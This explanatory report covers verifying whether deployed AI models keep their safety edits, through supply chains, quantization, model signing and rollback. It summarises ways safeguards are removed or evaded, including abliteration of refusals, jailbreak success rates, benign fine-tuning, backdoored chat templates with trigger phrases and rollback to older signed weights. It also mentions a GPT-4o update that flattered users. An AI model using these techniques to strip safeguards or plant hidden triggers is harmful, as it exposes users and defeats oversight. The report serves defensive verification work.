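# Verifying which safety edits a released or deployed AI model carries

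## What a safety edit is and what has to be verified

A safety edit is a change to a released AI model intended to make its behaviour safer. A developer might train a chatbot further so that it refuses requests it used to answer, or remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Such an edit is usually small relative to the model, takes few resources to make and about as few to undo, and leaves the model's name and most of its abilities unchanged. Someone who uses the model a few months later, perhaps through two or three other companies, therefore cannot easily tell whether their copy carries the edit. Verification means giving that person evidence they can rely on even if one of those companies is careless or lying.

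At present they would get little help from the developers' own documents. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, read the technical reports behind ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025 and a handful of image and video generators. They wanted to know, among other things, whether developers described any method for establishing which model a given copy is and what anyone has changed in it since release. None of the reports mentioned one. (A developer may of course use a method without writing about it, as Casper and colleagues point out.)

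### Weights, edits and quantized copies

A language model consists mostly of weights, often billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data after the initial training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines safety fine-tuning as fine-tuning that aims to make a model safer.

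Fine-tuning slightly changes the model's weights rather than inserting a rule. If W0 is the weights before a safety edit and W1 is the weights after it, the edit is the difference W1 − W0, called the drift, which has as many entries as the model has weights. Developers often train an adapter instead, which is cheaper. This leaves the original weight matrices alone and learns two thin matrices, U and V, whose product is added to them: W1 = W0 + UV. Developers can distribute an adapter as a small separate file or merge it into the weights, after which it looks like any other change.

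The changes to individual weights are tiny. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared a full fine-tuning run with an adapter run, both using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs. No weight in either run moved by more than a hundredth of the standard deviation of the base model's weights. The adapter run's total change was about a seventh of the full run's, and it left the vocabulary input and output layers bit-for-bit identical to the base model's. These figures come from one set of runs, and a refusal edit might look different, but they give an idea of what an inspector would be looking for.

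Quantization complicates the search because it rewrites a model's weights with fewer bits each, commonly 4 instead of 16, to make the model smaller and cheaper to run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, explain how this works in GGUF, a common file format for models that people run on their own machines. The program divides the weights into blocks and stores a scale for each block and a short whole-number code for each weight. A restored weight is roughly the scale times the code. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the scale is 0.01. A weight of 0.031 gets code 3 and is restored as 0.03. If a safety edit had moved that weight to 0.033, it would still get code 3, and the change would be lost. If the edit had instead moved a weight from 0.034 to 0.036, the code would go from 3 to 4, and a change of 0.002 would become a change of 0.01. How much of the edit survives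 depends on how rounding affects these changes across billions of weights. Casper and colleagues list quantization among the modifications that researchers have found to impair a model's safety.

### The route from developer to user

In an invented example of this route, developer A publishes the base weights W0. Weeks later, A fine-tunes the model to refuse requests for methods of self-harm and publishes the result, W1, with an announcement. B, a group that repackages models, downloads W1 and quantizes it into a GGUF file, Q. C, a host, runs Q on its own servers and sells access. A hospital that has read A's announcement uses that access to build a chat service for patients. The hospital and its regulator both want to know whether the model still carries the edit.

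Google, presenting a library for signing models in 2025, described at least three stages in a model's path to an application. One team trains a large model, another fine-tunes it for a purpose, and a third builds it into an application. Between stages the model usually passes through a hub, a website that stores and distributes models. Hugging Face is the largest, with about two million models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced 146 derivatives on the site to one IBM model. Of that model's eighteen direct descendants, five were fine-tuned versions and thirteen were quantizations.

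Groups like B are little known, but they account for a large share of model downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face in *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Among models created in the year to August 2025, three organisations that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of downloads. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, while DeepSeek, the most downloaded original developer, had 9.6%. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, but a great many people who believe they are running a developer's model are running an intermediary's version of it.

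Each party in the chain can change the model, and what the others see of the change differs a good deal.

A can change anything. Outsiders see the files A publishes and the accompanying model card, a page that describes the model. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) observe in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that readers have to take the card at face value, since nothing stops a publisher from lying on it.

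If a specialist firm had fine-tuned W1 on medical text before B obtained it, that training would have changed many of the same weights that hold the safety edit. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even benign fine-tuning can bring back harmful behaviour. If the firm published its weights, others could at least see that they differ from W1's.

At the hub, an employee or someone with a stolen login could replace a file. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face accounts, and that attackers upload models under names resembling those of well-known organisations.

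B chooses how to quantize. B might also start from W0 by mistake, which is easy to do if the two files have similar names. Besides weights, Q contains a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works with, and a chat template, which wraps the user's message in a standard frame before the model receives it. Changing either can alter the model's behaviour even if the weights stay the same. Anyone who downloads Q gets the finished file and has to rely on B's account of how it was made.

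C has the most freedom to make changes. It can swap Q for a cheaper file, add an adapter, put hidden instructions in front of every conversation or filter the answers, and outsiders can't see any of these changes. It may also have fetched the wrong file by mistake. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), some producers sign their models (the chipmaker NVIDIA signs those in its catalogue), but checking the signature when a server loads the model is still a manual step.

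The hospital can add its own instructions and see the answers. The regulator sees only what the hospital and C hand over. Neither can count on finding a written record of the chain. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research that found dependencies between models to be "often implicit and poorly tracked".

### What software security has to offer

Software engineers have long had a similar problem. A user who receives a compiled program cannot read it to learn where it came from or what went into it. Engineers' remedies start from the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, so two people can check that they hold the same file by comparing hashes.

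A signature ties a hash to a person or organisation. In Sigstore, a widely used signing system, the software computes a short hash of the content and then signs that hash (*Sentry*, 2025). Anyone can check the signature. A valid one proves that the holder of a particular key or identity approved exactly these bytes, but not that the content is safe.

A provenance statement is a signed, machine-readable claim about who made a file, from which inputs and with which tool. Software engineers call this an attestation. Chip designers use the same word for a signed report that a processor produces, listing the software and data it has loaded into a protected area. This is hardware attestation, and it requires trust in the chip and its maker, whereas a provenance statement requires trust in whoever signed it.

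Reproducible builds reduce the need for trust. An independent party compiles the published source code in a recorded environment and checks that the result matches the released program bit for bit. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, pass this test when Debian's own machines rebuild them under deliberately varied conditions.

Meiklejohn and colleagues map the software chain onto models. Training data correspond roughly to the components a program depends on, training code to source code, the training run to the build, and the trained model to the finished program. The comparison works well for signing, because weights can be signed like any other file, but less well once someone transforms the file. A's signature covers W1, but the hospital's answers come from Q, which has a different hash. B could sign Q, but Liu and Tsai note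 that a dishonest quantizer can put a valid signature on a tampered file. To connect Q with W1, someone has to repeat the quantization and compare the result with Q.

The larger difference is that a safety edit is harder to read than a software patch. A patch lists the lines a programmer removed and the lines that replaced them, and a competent reviewer can work out what they do. A safety edit is a very long list of small numbers, none of which means anything alone. Google calls models an "uninspectable collection of weights".

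In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own edits. They made 4,760 small adapters, each of which gave a model a hidden enthusiasm for one topic that surfaced only after a trigger phrase. They then used all but 100 of these to train a further adapter that made the altered model name its topic. On the 100 held back, the model's descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.21 when the altered model was simply asked what it had been trained on. But an adapter trained to reveal hidden topics was essentially useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa. This approach can therefore help an inspector who has the weights and already knows what kind of change to look for. No such tool yet exists for arbitrary edits, so a regulator who wants to know what one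 does must compare files, repeat computations or test behaviour.

### Downloadable and hosted models

Which of those an inspector can do depends on their access to the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access, from models that no outsider can query, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to models whose weights anyone may download. For verification, the main distinction is whether the inspector has the weights file. If they do, they can hash it, compare it with W0 and W1, and run as many tests as they like. Otherwise, they can only send questions to a server and study the answers.

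A downloadable model is easy to inspect but hard to control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can tamper with open models at will and easily disable external safeguards such as content filters. Bengio and colleagues add that the developer of a downloadable model cannot guarantee that anyone adopts an update, while a host can give a fix to all its users at once. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, a model with publicly released weights and over three million downloads a month.

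A host that can fix a model for all its customers at once can also undo the fix. C could remove A's edit for every customer tonight, and the hospital would have no model file to check for the change.

An open model can have this problem too. In the example, W0, W1 and Q are all public, so the hospital could download Q from the hub and hash it to confirm that it is B's file. But the hospital's patients talk to C's servers, and the hash of the file on the hub is no evidence about the file on those servers. For the hospital, this is a hosted model, whatever its licence permits. The hospital could check the file it uses if it ran Q on its own machines, but it may not have the hardware and staff to do so.

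### Five claims in one promise

When A, B or C tells the hospital that the safety edit is in place, the statement could mean any of five things. Each needs different evidence and can be false while others are true.

| Claim | In the example | A way for it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | B published the file Q | An impostor uploads a file under B's name |
| Derivation | Q is W0 plus A's declared edit, quantized as B declared | B publishes and signs a file made from W0 |
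| Execution | C's servers use Q to produce the answers | C stores Q and runs a cheaper file |
| Effect | The model refuses the requests that the edit targets | Everyone used the right files, but quantization weakened the edit |
| No undeclared change | Nobody altered anything else that affects behaviour | The refusals work, and someone has also planted a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present |

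Derivation in this case has two steps, from W0 to W1 and from W1 to Q, and a different party carries out each. Proving that B quantized W1 faithfully does not prove that W1 contains the edit A described.

A hospital with little time should probably start with the claim about effect, by testing whether the chat service refuses dangerous requests. That test is not enough on its own, because it covers only the questions the tester thought of, on the day of the test. C could change the file the next morning. A quite different model might also pass, with other faults that A's documentation never mentions. Regulators often need to know who broke a promise, as well as whether the service misbehaves. If the refusals fail, the fault could lie with A's training, B's quantization or C's servers, and the service's behaviour will rarely show which. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large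 Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues for this reason that every party in the chain needs its own integrity check, so that each can be held accountable for its own contribution.

The last claim is the hardest to verify. An exact match between Q and an independent recomputation would rule out most undeclared changes to the file, but it would not show that the inputs were clean. Liu and Tsai point out that if the weights going into the quantizer are already malicious, a faithful recomputation reproduces the malicious result. A match also would not cover the instructions and filters that C adds around the model. Testing can refute the claim with one bad answer but cannot establish it, because a backdoor's trigger may be among the inputs that nobody tried.

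## How little it takes to add, remove or lose a safety edit

The five claims are harder to check because a safety edit usually leaves only a small mark on a model. Even the heaviest kind of edit doesn't change the file's size or the number and arrangement of its weights, and the lightest kind doesn't change the weights at all.

### From full fine-tuning to a learned prefix

A developer can change a model thoroughly by fine-tuning all of its weights. This takes the most data and computing power, so it tends to come with major releases, which typically happen once or twice a year, according to *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025). Between releases, customers keep running a model with known faults. Fixing those faults with an adapter takes less data and computing power.

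A direct weight edit needs little or no training. Someone finds the part of the model that governs a behaviour and alters the weights there. Unlearning aims to remove specific knowledge, such as how to grow a dangerous pathogen, while keeping the rest of what the model knows about biology. This is hard to do well, and Casper and colleagues note that developers struggle to remove or greatly change what a model has already learned.

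The lightest form of safety edit is the policy patch, which Arif and colleagues named after the software patch. A language model begins by turning each unit of text into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. The patch is fifty extra lists that correspond to no actual words, and the software puts them in front of whatever the user types. Arif and colleagues first train the patch so that the model imitates a safer model's answers. They then train it on pairs of answers, one from each model, with the safer model's answer marked as better. They need only the text of the safer model's answers, so they can use a model that they reach over the internet.

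A safety edit stored as a rank-8 adapter for a 4096 by 4096 matrix has only 0.39% as many numbers as the matrix itself. The matrix has 16,777,216 entries, while the adapter consists of a 4096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4096 matrix, with 65,536 entries in total. At two bytes per number, the full matrix takes up about 34 megabytes and the adapter 131 kilobytes. If the developer merges the adapter, the edit spreads over the whole matrix and the file stays the same size as before, because the product of the two thin matrices is also 4096 by 4096.

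The policy patch is smaller still. Its fifty lists of 4,096 make 204,800 numbers for the entire model. Arif and colleagues compared it with two adapters on Llama 2 7B, using prompts that tend to draw toxic language out of a model:

| Edit | Numbers learned | Share of the model | Training time | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-16 adapter | 40 million | 0.59% | 2.3 hours | 73% |
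| Rank-1 adapter | 2.5 million | 0.04% | 2.0 hours | 69% |
| Policy patch | 0.2 million | 0.003% | 1.7 hours | 69% |

Arif and colleagues emphasise that the patch is about 200 times smaller than the rank-16 adapter. The rank-1 adapter seems the fairer comparison, since it did exactly as well, and the patch is about twelve times smaller than that. The patch took less than two hours to train and fits in 400 kilobytes, while the model takes up roughly 13 gigabytes. On three other models, all already quantized to 4 bits, a patch reduced the success rate of harmful requests to about that of the safer model it imitated.

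However, checking the weights file can't confirm that the patch is in use, because the patch sits outside the weights. A host has to attach it to every conversation, and if the host forgets, the safety edit is missing even though the weights file still has the right hash and a valid signature.

### Taking an edit out

Removing a safety edit is cheap too. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI whose weights anyone can download. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that two techniques that did not change the weights worked 64% and 92% of the time, and that a direct weight edit that removed the refusals worked every time. That edit took about 2,200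 hours of processor time and cost about $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need only $1,200. The original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the edited model refused between 2% and 12%. The edited model did no worse on science questions.

Vonk points out that Anthropic sells closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, so the company has a reason to publicise the result. But people with different motives give similar figures. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the publisher of one modified GLM-5.3 advertises that the model refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests.

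Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which are all tags that advertise the removal of safeguards. These models made up about 0.3% of those on the site. "Abliteration" is the usual name for a direct weight edit that removes refusals. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed for breaking into systems, and in early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 marketed for offensive hacking. It left up another version from the same publisher that also had its refusals removed.

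The 6,500 are the easy cases for a verifier because their publishers say what they did. The count does not include anyone who removed an edit without saying so, and it would not include group B in the hospital example if the group quantized the wrong file. The count shows that removal is routine, but it can't be used to estimate how many copies have lost a safety edit without their users knowing.

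### What else changes when the refusals go

Abliteration removes a safety edit by changing W1 further rather than by restoring W0. This produces a third set of weights, which may differ from both W0 and W1 in ways nobody intended. An inspector who establishes that a file is not W0 has therefore not shown that the edit is in place.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) looked for such unintended differences. It compared two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, with versions from which the same third party had removed the refusals. All four models played the research director of an investment fund. They read the same briefings on 60 Warsaw-listed shares for each of 18 weeks and predicted five times per case whether the share would rise or fall, making 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 in all. Fafuła chose this task because it is close to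 a coin flip. Skill hardly helps, so a steady difference between two versions of a model must come from inclination. The task also contains nothing to refuse, and the original models never refused.

The modified Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0), and the modified Qwen did so 7.4 points more often (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data, along with two others that had less support. The second was that the modified models would express low confidence less often, but almost no prediction by any of the four models fell below the registered threshold for low confidence. The third was that the modified models would use fewer words of doubt. Both did, but Fafuła had not fixed the word list in advance as promised, and so reports the result as exploratory. Average stated confidence,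 also exploratory, fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Qwen.

This is one task, in Polish, with one party's removal method and a mostly rising market, so it is too little evidence to conclude that such models are optimistic in general. But the modified models do seem to have differed from the originals on a subject unrelated to refusals, and ordinary checks would probably have missed the difference. All four models always answered in the required format, and the two Qwen versions were indistinguishable on every measure of how well they followed instructions. Fafuła found the difference by running both versions on the same cases thousands of times, which a hospital without the original model could not do.

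Fafuła also hashed every file in the four packages and found that the modified Gemma came with an older chat template, which garbled the instructions at the start of each conversation. Fafuła had to discard that model's first run and repeat it with the original template. If Fafuła had compared only the weights, the garbled instructions would have looked like an effect of the removal.

### Losing an edit by accident

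A model can lose a safety edit without anyone intending it. In 2023 Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless examples could weaken its refusals, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four later studies that found the same. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on just 100 harmless examples. Before fine-tuning, the models gave unsafe answers to almost none of a standard set of harmful requests. Afterwards, in the worst case, they gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of the requests. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%.

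A company cannot rely on choosing its training examples carefully to preserve a model's refusals, though some examples may do more damage than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that harmless examples are especially damaging when they resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations. Guo and colleagues tested a related idea by comparing the examples that conflicted most with the safety training, those that conflicted least, and a random set. All three sets broke the refusals to a comparable degree.

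Guo and colleagues also found that after the harmless fine-tuning, the model's internal signal for refusing still builds up from layer to layer as it processes a harmful request. But the signal for complying now builds up earlier and higher, and overrides it. This would explain why the damage is easy to repair. A few safety examples brought the refusals back, and starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without any training. The firm in the hospital example that fine-tunes on medical text could probably fix the problem in an afternoon, if it tested for it. Because the refusal signal persists even when the model complies, traces of safety training inside a model are poor evidence that the model refuses anything.

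Quantization can undo an edit without any training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first showed this for unlearning. In its most striking example, a model trained to forget a collection of books retained 13% of its original knowledge of them before quantization and about 89% after.

The cause is the rounding described earlier, which erases more of an edit when the steps are wider. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the step width as Δ = (w_max − w_min) / 2^N for a quantizer with N bits per weight. If the weights run from −0.08 to 0.08, 4 bits give 16 steps, each 0.01 wide. Suppose an edit moves each weight by 0.0002, which is about the largest movement in the reinforcement-learning runs described earlier if the weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. A weight gets a different code only if it was within 0.0002 of the step boundary it moved toward. If weights are equally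 likely to lie anywhere within a step, that is true of 0.0002 / 0.01, or 2%, of them, and the other 98% get the same code as without the edit. With 8 bits the steps are sixteen times narrower, and about 32% of the codes change.

The 2% that do change each move by a full 0.01, fifty times as far as the developer intended, so what remains of the edit is sparse and crude. In a 4096 by 4096 matrix, 2% is still about 335,000 codes, so a bit-by-bit comparison would show that the two quantized files differ. An inspector could therefore prove that B's file came from the edited weights, even if the model behaved as though it had never had the edit.

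Quantization need not undo unlearning. *KUDA* (2026) presents an unlearning method and tests it at 8 and 4 bits. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the quantized models did no better than the unlearned model at full precision, although 4-bit quantization reduced their general ability somewhat. The team was testing its own method, but the result suggests that whether an edit survives depends on how the developer made it. Nobody can tell from the file or its documentation whether an edit has survived, so somebody has to test the quantized model.

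The third way to lose an edit is merging, which combines several models by averaging their weights. Averaging the edited weights W1 with the base weights W0 gives W0 + (W1 − W0)/2, so half the edit remains. If the edited model is averaged with three unedited copies, a quarter remains. The effect of half an edit on behaviour is hard to predict.

Combining two safety edits can also remove most of their benefit. Arif and colleagues made one patch against toxic language and another against gender bias, and averaged the two. The toxic rate on their test prompts was 100% without a patch, 43% with the toxicity patch, and 100% again with the averaged patch. Averaging also removed most of the improvement on bias. Training a single patch on the two problems in turn, with some of the first problem's examples mixed into the second round, worked better and gave a toxic rate of 58%. These patches were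 prefixes on one small model, and merging whole models may give different results, though Arif and colleagues cite earlier work in which edits also interfered with each other when researchers averaged weights.

### Edits built to last

Guo and colleagues tried to make safety edits less fragile with two gentler ways of fine-tuning, one that trains only an adapter and one that favours solutions where small changes in the weights matter less. Both reduced the damage from fine-tuning on small amounts of harmless data, but the protection weakened with more data. Both also depend on the cooperation of whoever does the later fine-tuning, so they don't help against someone who wants to remove the refusals.

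Vonk reports that Zhipu said it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after launching the model, so it could finish evaluating and hardening it. Modified versions nevertheless appeared online within days of the weights' release.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that the most a developer can hope for is to make this laborious. They report more durable results from filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In one case the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work for knowledge of whole scientific fields, such as the parts of biology relevant to weapons, though one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It does not produce lasting protection for simpler tendencies, such as avoiding toxic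 language or refusing harmful requests. The edit in the hospital example, refusing to describe methods of self-harm, is one of these simpler tendencies.

Filtering also leaves a verifier with no earlier version of the model to compare with. The evidence is in the training data, which developers of open models often do not release.

### Telling the two versions apart

Suppose an engineer at C finds two unlabelled files on a server, one quantized from W0 and the other from W1 with the same settings. The weights take up the same number of bytes in both files because their number and the bits per weight are the same. The tokenizer and chat template may well be identical too. A general test of ability probably won't help, given that Anthropic removed nearly all of GLM-5.3's refusals without lowering its science results. Measuring how much the weights differ from W0 would show that one file had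 changed, but a small change can remove an edit as easily as add one. File names are unreliable because anyone with access can change them.

The engineer can still compute each file's hash and compare it with the one B published for the right file, if B did publish one and the engineer has reason to trust it. The engineer can also ask both models the questions that the edit is supposed to make them refuse. The results apply only to the file checked. If someone at C then fine-tunes that file on a hundred harmless customer queries, the model may lose its refusals the same day, and the engineer will have to repeat both checks.

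## What a signature on model weights proves

The engineer at C who compares hashes needs a reason to trust the hash B published, because anyone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash next to it. A signature is harder to fake because the attacker would also need B's key or login.

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), named after the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Its free signing tool reached version 1.0 on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced the file format as a formal specification on 25 June. Version 1.1.1 of the tool, released on 10 October 2025, was still the latest in April 2026. Its developers label the tool alpha software.

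### From files to a signature

Suppose A wants to sign W1. The release is a folder with several large weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer and a chat template.

The tool starts by computing a hash of every file, f1 to fn. It then writes a manifest, M, which lists each file's path, p, next to its hash:

M = [(p1, H(f1)), (p2, H(f2)), …, (pn, H(fn))]

The manifest is tiny compared with the model, but it identifies the exact contents of every file it lists. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes how the tool packages it. The tool puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format software engineers use for claims about files. It signs the statement and puts it in an envelope with the signature. It then bundles the envelope with whatever a checker will need, such as a certificate. The bundle is one small file stored beside the model,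 which is unchanged.

A creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A could keep a private key for years, or use a certificate issued by its own company. But someone has to guard a long-lived key and replace it if it leaks, and Google (2025) notes that the average developer would rather not do this.

The tool therefore uses Sigstore without a permanent key by default. An engineer at A logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that login. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model. An automated training job can also log in, and the certificate then identifies the job rather than a person.

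Sigstore then enters the signature and the certificate in a transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. Because the entry shows when A signed, users can still check the signature after the certificate has expired. If a dishonest employee signs a different model in A's name, an entry also appears under A's identity. This exposes the misuse only if someone checks the log, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch it for entries they did not make.

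On the user's side, the tool checks that the signature on M is valid, that it comes from the identity the user expects, and that the log contains the entry. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with M. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting the configuration file from a signed model makes the check fail with the message "Signature mismatch".

A valid signature on a company's model may not come from that company. In the same demonstration, the reader downloads one of IBM's Granite models, signs it with their own login, and successfully verifies the signature. To check whether IBM signed the model, a user must enter the address given in IBM's instructions, Granite.Preview@ibm.com, as the expected identity, and must have got that address from a reliable source.

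### How many models carry one

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and that the catalogue was the first major model hub to offer signatures. One of its examples is Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA signed that copy, so checking the signature shows that NVIDIA published the files. The user still has to trust NVIDIA that they match what Meta released, much as the hospital has to trust B.

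Checking is still laborious for models that NVIDIA packages to run on customers' servers. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells the user to look up a 64-character identifier, use it to find the model's version label, download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate separately, and run the tool. The version label in the worked example is "bf16-tool-calling-fix", which appears to name an edit. The signature check compares files with hashes, so it cannot confirm that the fix is in the weights.

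Elsewhere, signing is mostly at the trial stage. IBM calls its Granite signatures experimental, and Red Hat's *Release Notes* list model signing as a "Technology Preview". OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different arrangement that Google tried on Kaggle, its model hub. Authors uploaded models as usual, and the hub automatically signed them under the uploader's identity. This would get many models signed quickly because authors would not have to do anything extra.

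Hugging Face has long let authors sign individual changes to a repository with a personal key. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that few did so. It also noted that any member with write access to an organisation's repositories can modify all of its models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that the site had no stated policy on signing.

No one seems to have published a count of how many popular models carry an OMS signature. DepScope, a site that tracks software packages, recorded about 1,584 downloads of the signing tool per week in April 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company can install the tool once and check thousands of models with it, but the figure still looks small next to a hub with millions of models.

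That hub may soon change owners. NVIDIA confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, and the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026) describes a Reuters report that by late October the US Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI. If the deal goes through, NVIDIA, which already signs its own catalogue, could bring signing to the hub where it is most needed.

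### What the hospital learns

In the hospital example, suppose A signs both W0 and W1, and B signs Q. Anyone who downloads W1 can confirm that A published it, and anyone who downloads Q can confirm that it came from B. This settles the claim about origin. If an impostor uploads a file under B's name, the file will fail the check as long as the user knows B's real identity.

The signatures don't help with the other four claims. The manifests for W0 and W1 probably list the same file names and differ only in the hashes, which look like random characters. Nobody can tell from the signature alone whether W0 or W1 contains the refusal training. A would have to state that separately, preferably in a signed provenance statement. If an engineer at A uploaded and signed the wrong folder, that signature would also be valid.

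A's signature is not valid for Q, and B could put an equally valid signature on a file made from W0. The hospital could ask C for a copy of Q and B's signature, but these would not show which file C runs.

### A valid signature on the old weights

Suppose A published and signed W0 in March and W1 in April. In June, C wants a model that refuses less, so it downloads and runs W0. When a regulator's inspector visits, C produces the weights and A's signature, and the check succeeds because A did sign those files. The inspector would notice the problem only by comparing the files' hashes with those of W1.

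Security engineers call it a rollback when someone supplies an old version that still has a valid signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* notes that, for models in general, any file the accepted identity has ever signed will pass the signature check, so an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an older revision or even a different model from the same publisher.

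Ordinary software has long had this problem, because attackers reinstall old versions with known holes. The Update Framework, a 2010 design for secure software updates, defends against this by having the publisher sign both the files and a list of the current ones. The list has a version number and an expiry date. Suppose list 7 names W0 and list 8 names W1. An updater that has seen list 8 will refuse list 7. An attacker might therefore try to block list 8 from reaching an updater, which would then keep accepting list 7 until it expires. If the publisher has to renew its signed statement of what is current every day, the attacker can hold the updater back for about a day before the updater detects that its information is out of date.

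The other common remedy is revocation, in which a publisher withdraws a key or names particular files that users should no longer accept. Many PCs, for instance, keep a list of start-up programs that have valid signatures but known security holes, and refuse to run them.

Model signing has very little of this. The Sigstore certificate expires, but the log entry is there to keep the signature valid afterwards. The OMS manifest is a list of files and hashes, with no standard expiry date or version counter. The format reserves an optional section for additional fields, and in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed the model version among the information they hoped to add. The transparency log shows when A signed each release, but an entry for W1 does not record that W1 replaces W0. According to Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available*, its software can fetch new key material through The Update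 Framework, but nothing comparable exists for the models people sign with Sigstore.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery* describes a partial fix, proposed for KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers. The operator writes the expected hash into the server's settings, and the server refuses to start if the downloaded model doesn't match. With W1's hash in the settings, the server won't start with W0, even though W0's signature is valid. The operator can also require a signature from a particular identity for a particular model name and, where available, version. The proposal leaves open how to make sure that a version is recent.

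The check would add almost no time if the hash were computed during the download. For a 140-gigabyte model, about the size of one with 70 billion weights, this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Computing the hash in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, because the machine had to read the whole model from disk again. As of July 2026, the proposal was still under review.

A pinned hash protects an honest operator from mistakes and from attackers who control the storage. It protects the hospital less, because C writes the settings and can change them. Someone also has to update the hash whenever A releases a better version. The server checks the hash only once, when it loads the model, so it would miss later changes by someone with access to the machine.

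Revoking W0 would be awkward for A. Researchers have good reasons to keep using it, including to measure what the safety edit did, and people who have downloaded it can ignore the revocation. A needs to convey that W0 is genuine but lacks the edit, and a check that only succeeds or fails does this poorly. A dated, signed list of current versions would convey it better, and a regulator could then ask C why it was running a version that was not on the list.

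### Signing more than the weights

Everything so far assumes that the signature covers the whole release, but often it doesn't. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, while people continue to edit templates and settings like ordinary code. An attacker can then change the model's behaviour without changing any signed file. Signing the entire release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the paper's attack, but open model hubs rarely do this.

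The chat template is the most important of these other files. It is a small program that runs before each reply, and it can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* tested altered templates with roughly 72,000 queries to 18 models. When a user's message included a trigger phrase written into the template, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without the phrase, the researchers found no measurable difference from normal. The weights were the same throughout, and the altered files passed every security scan that Hugging Face applied.

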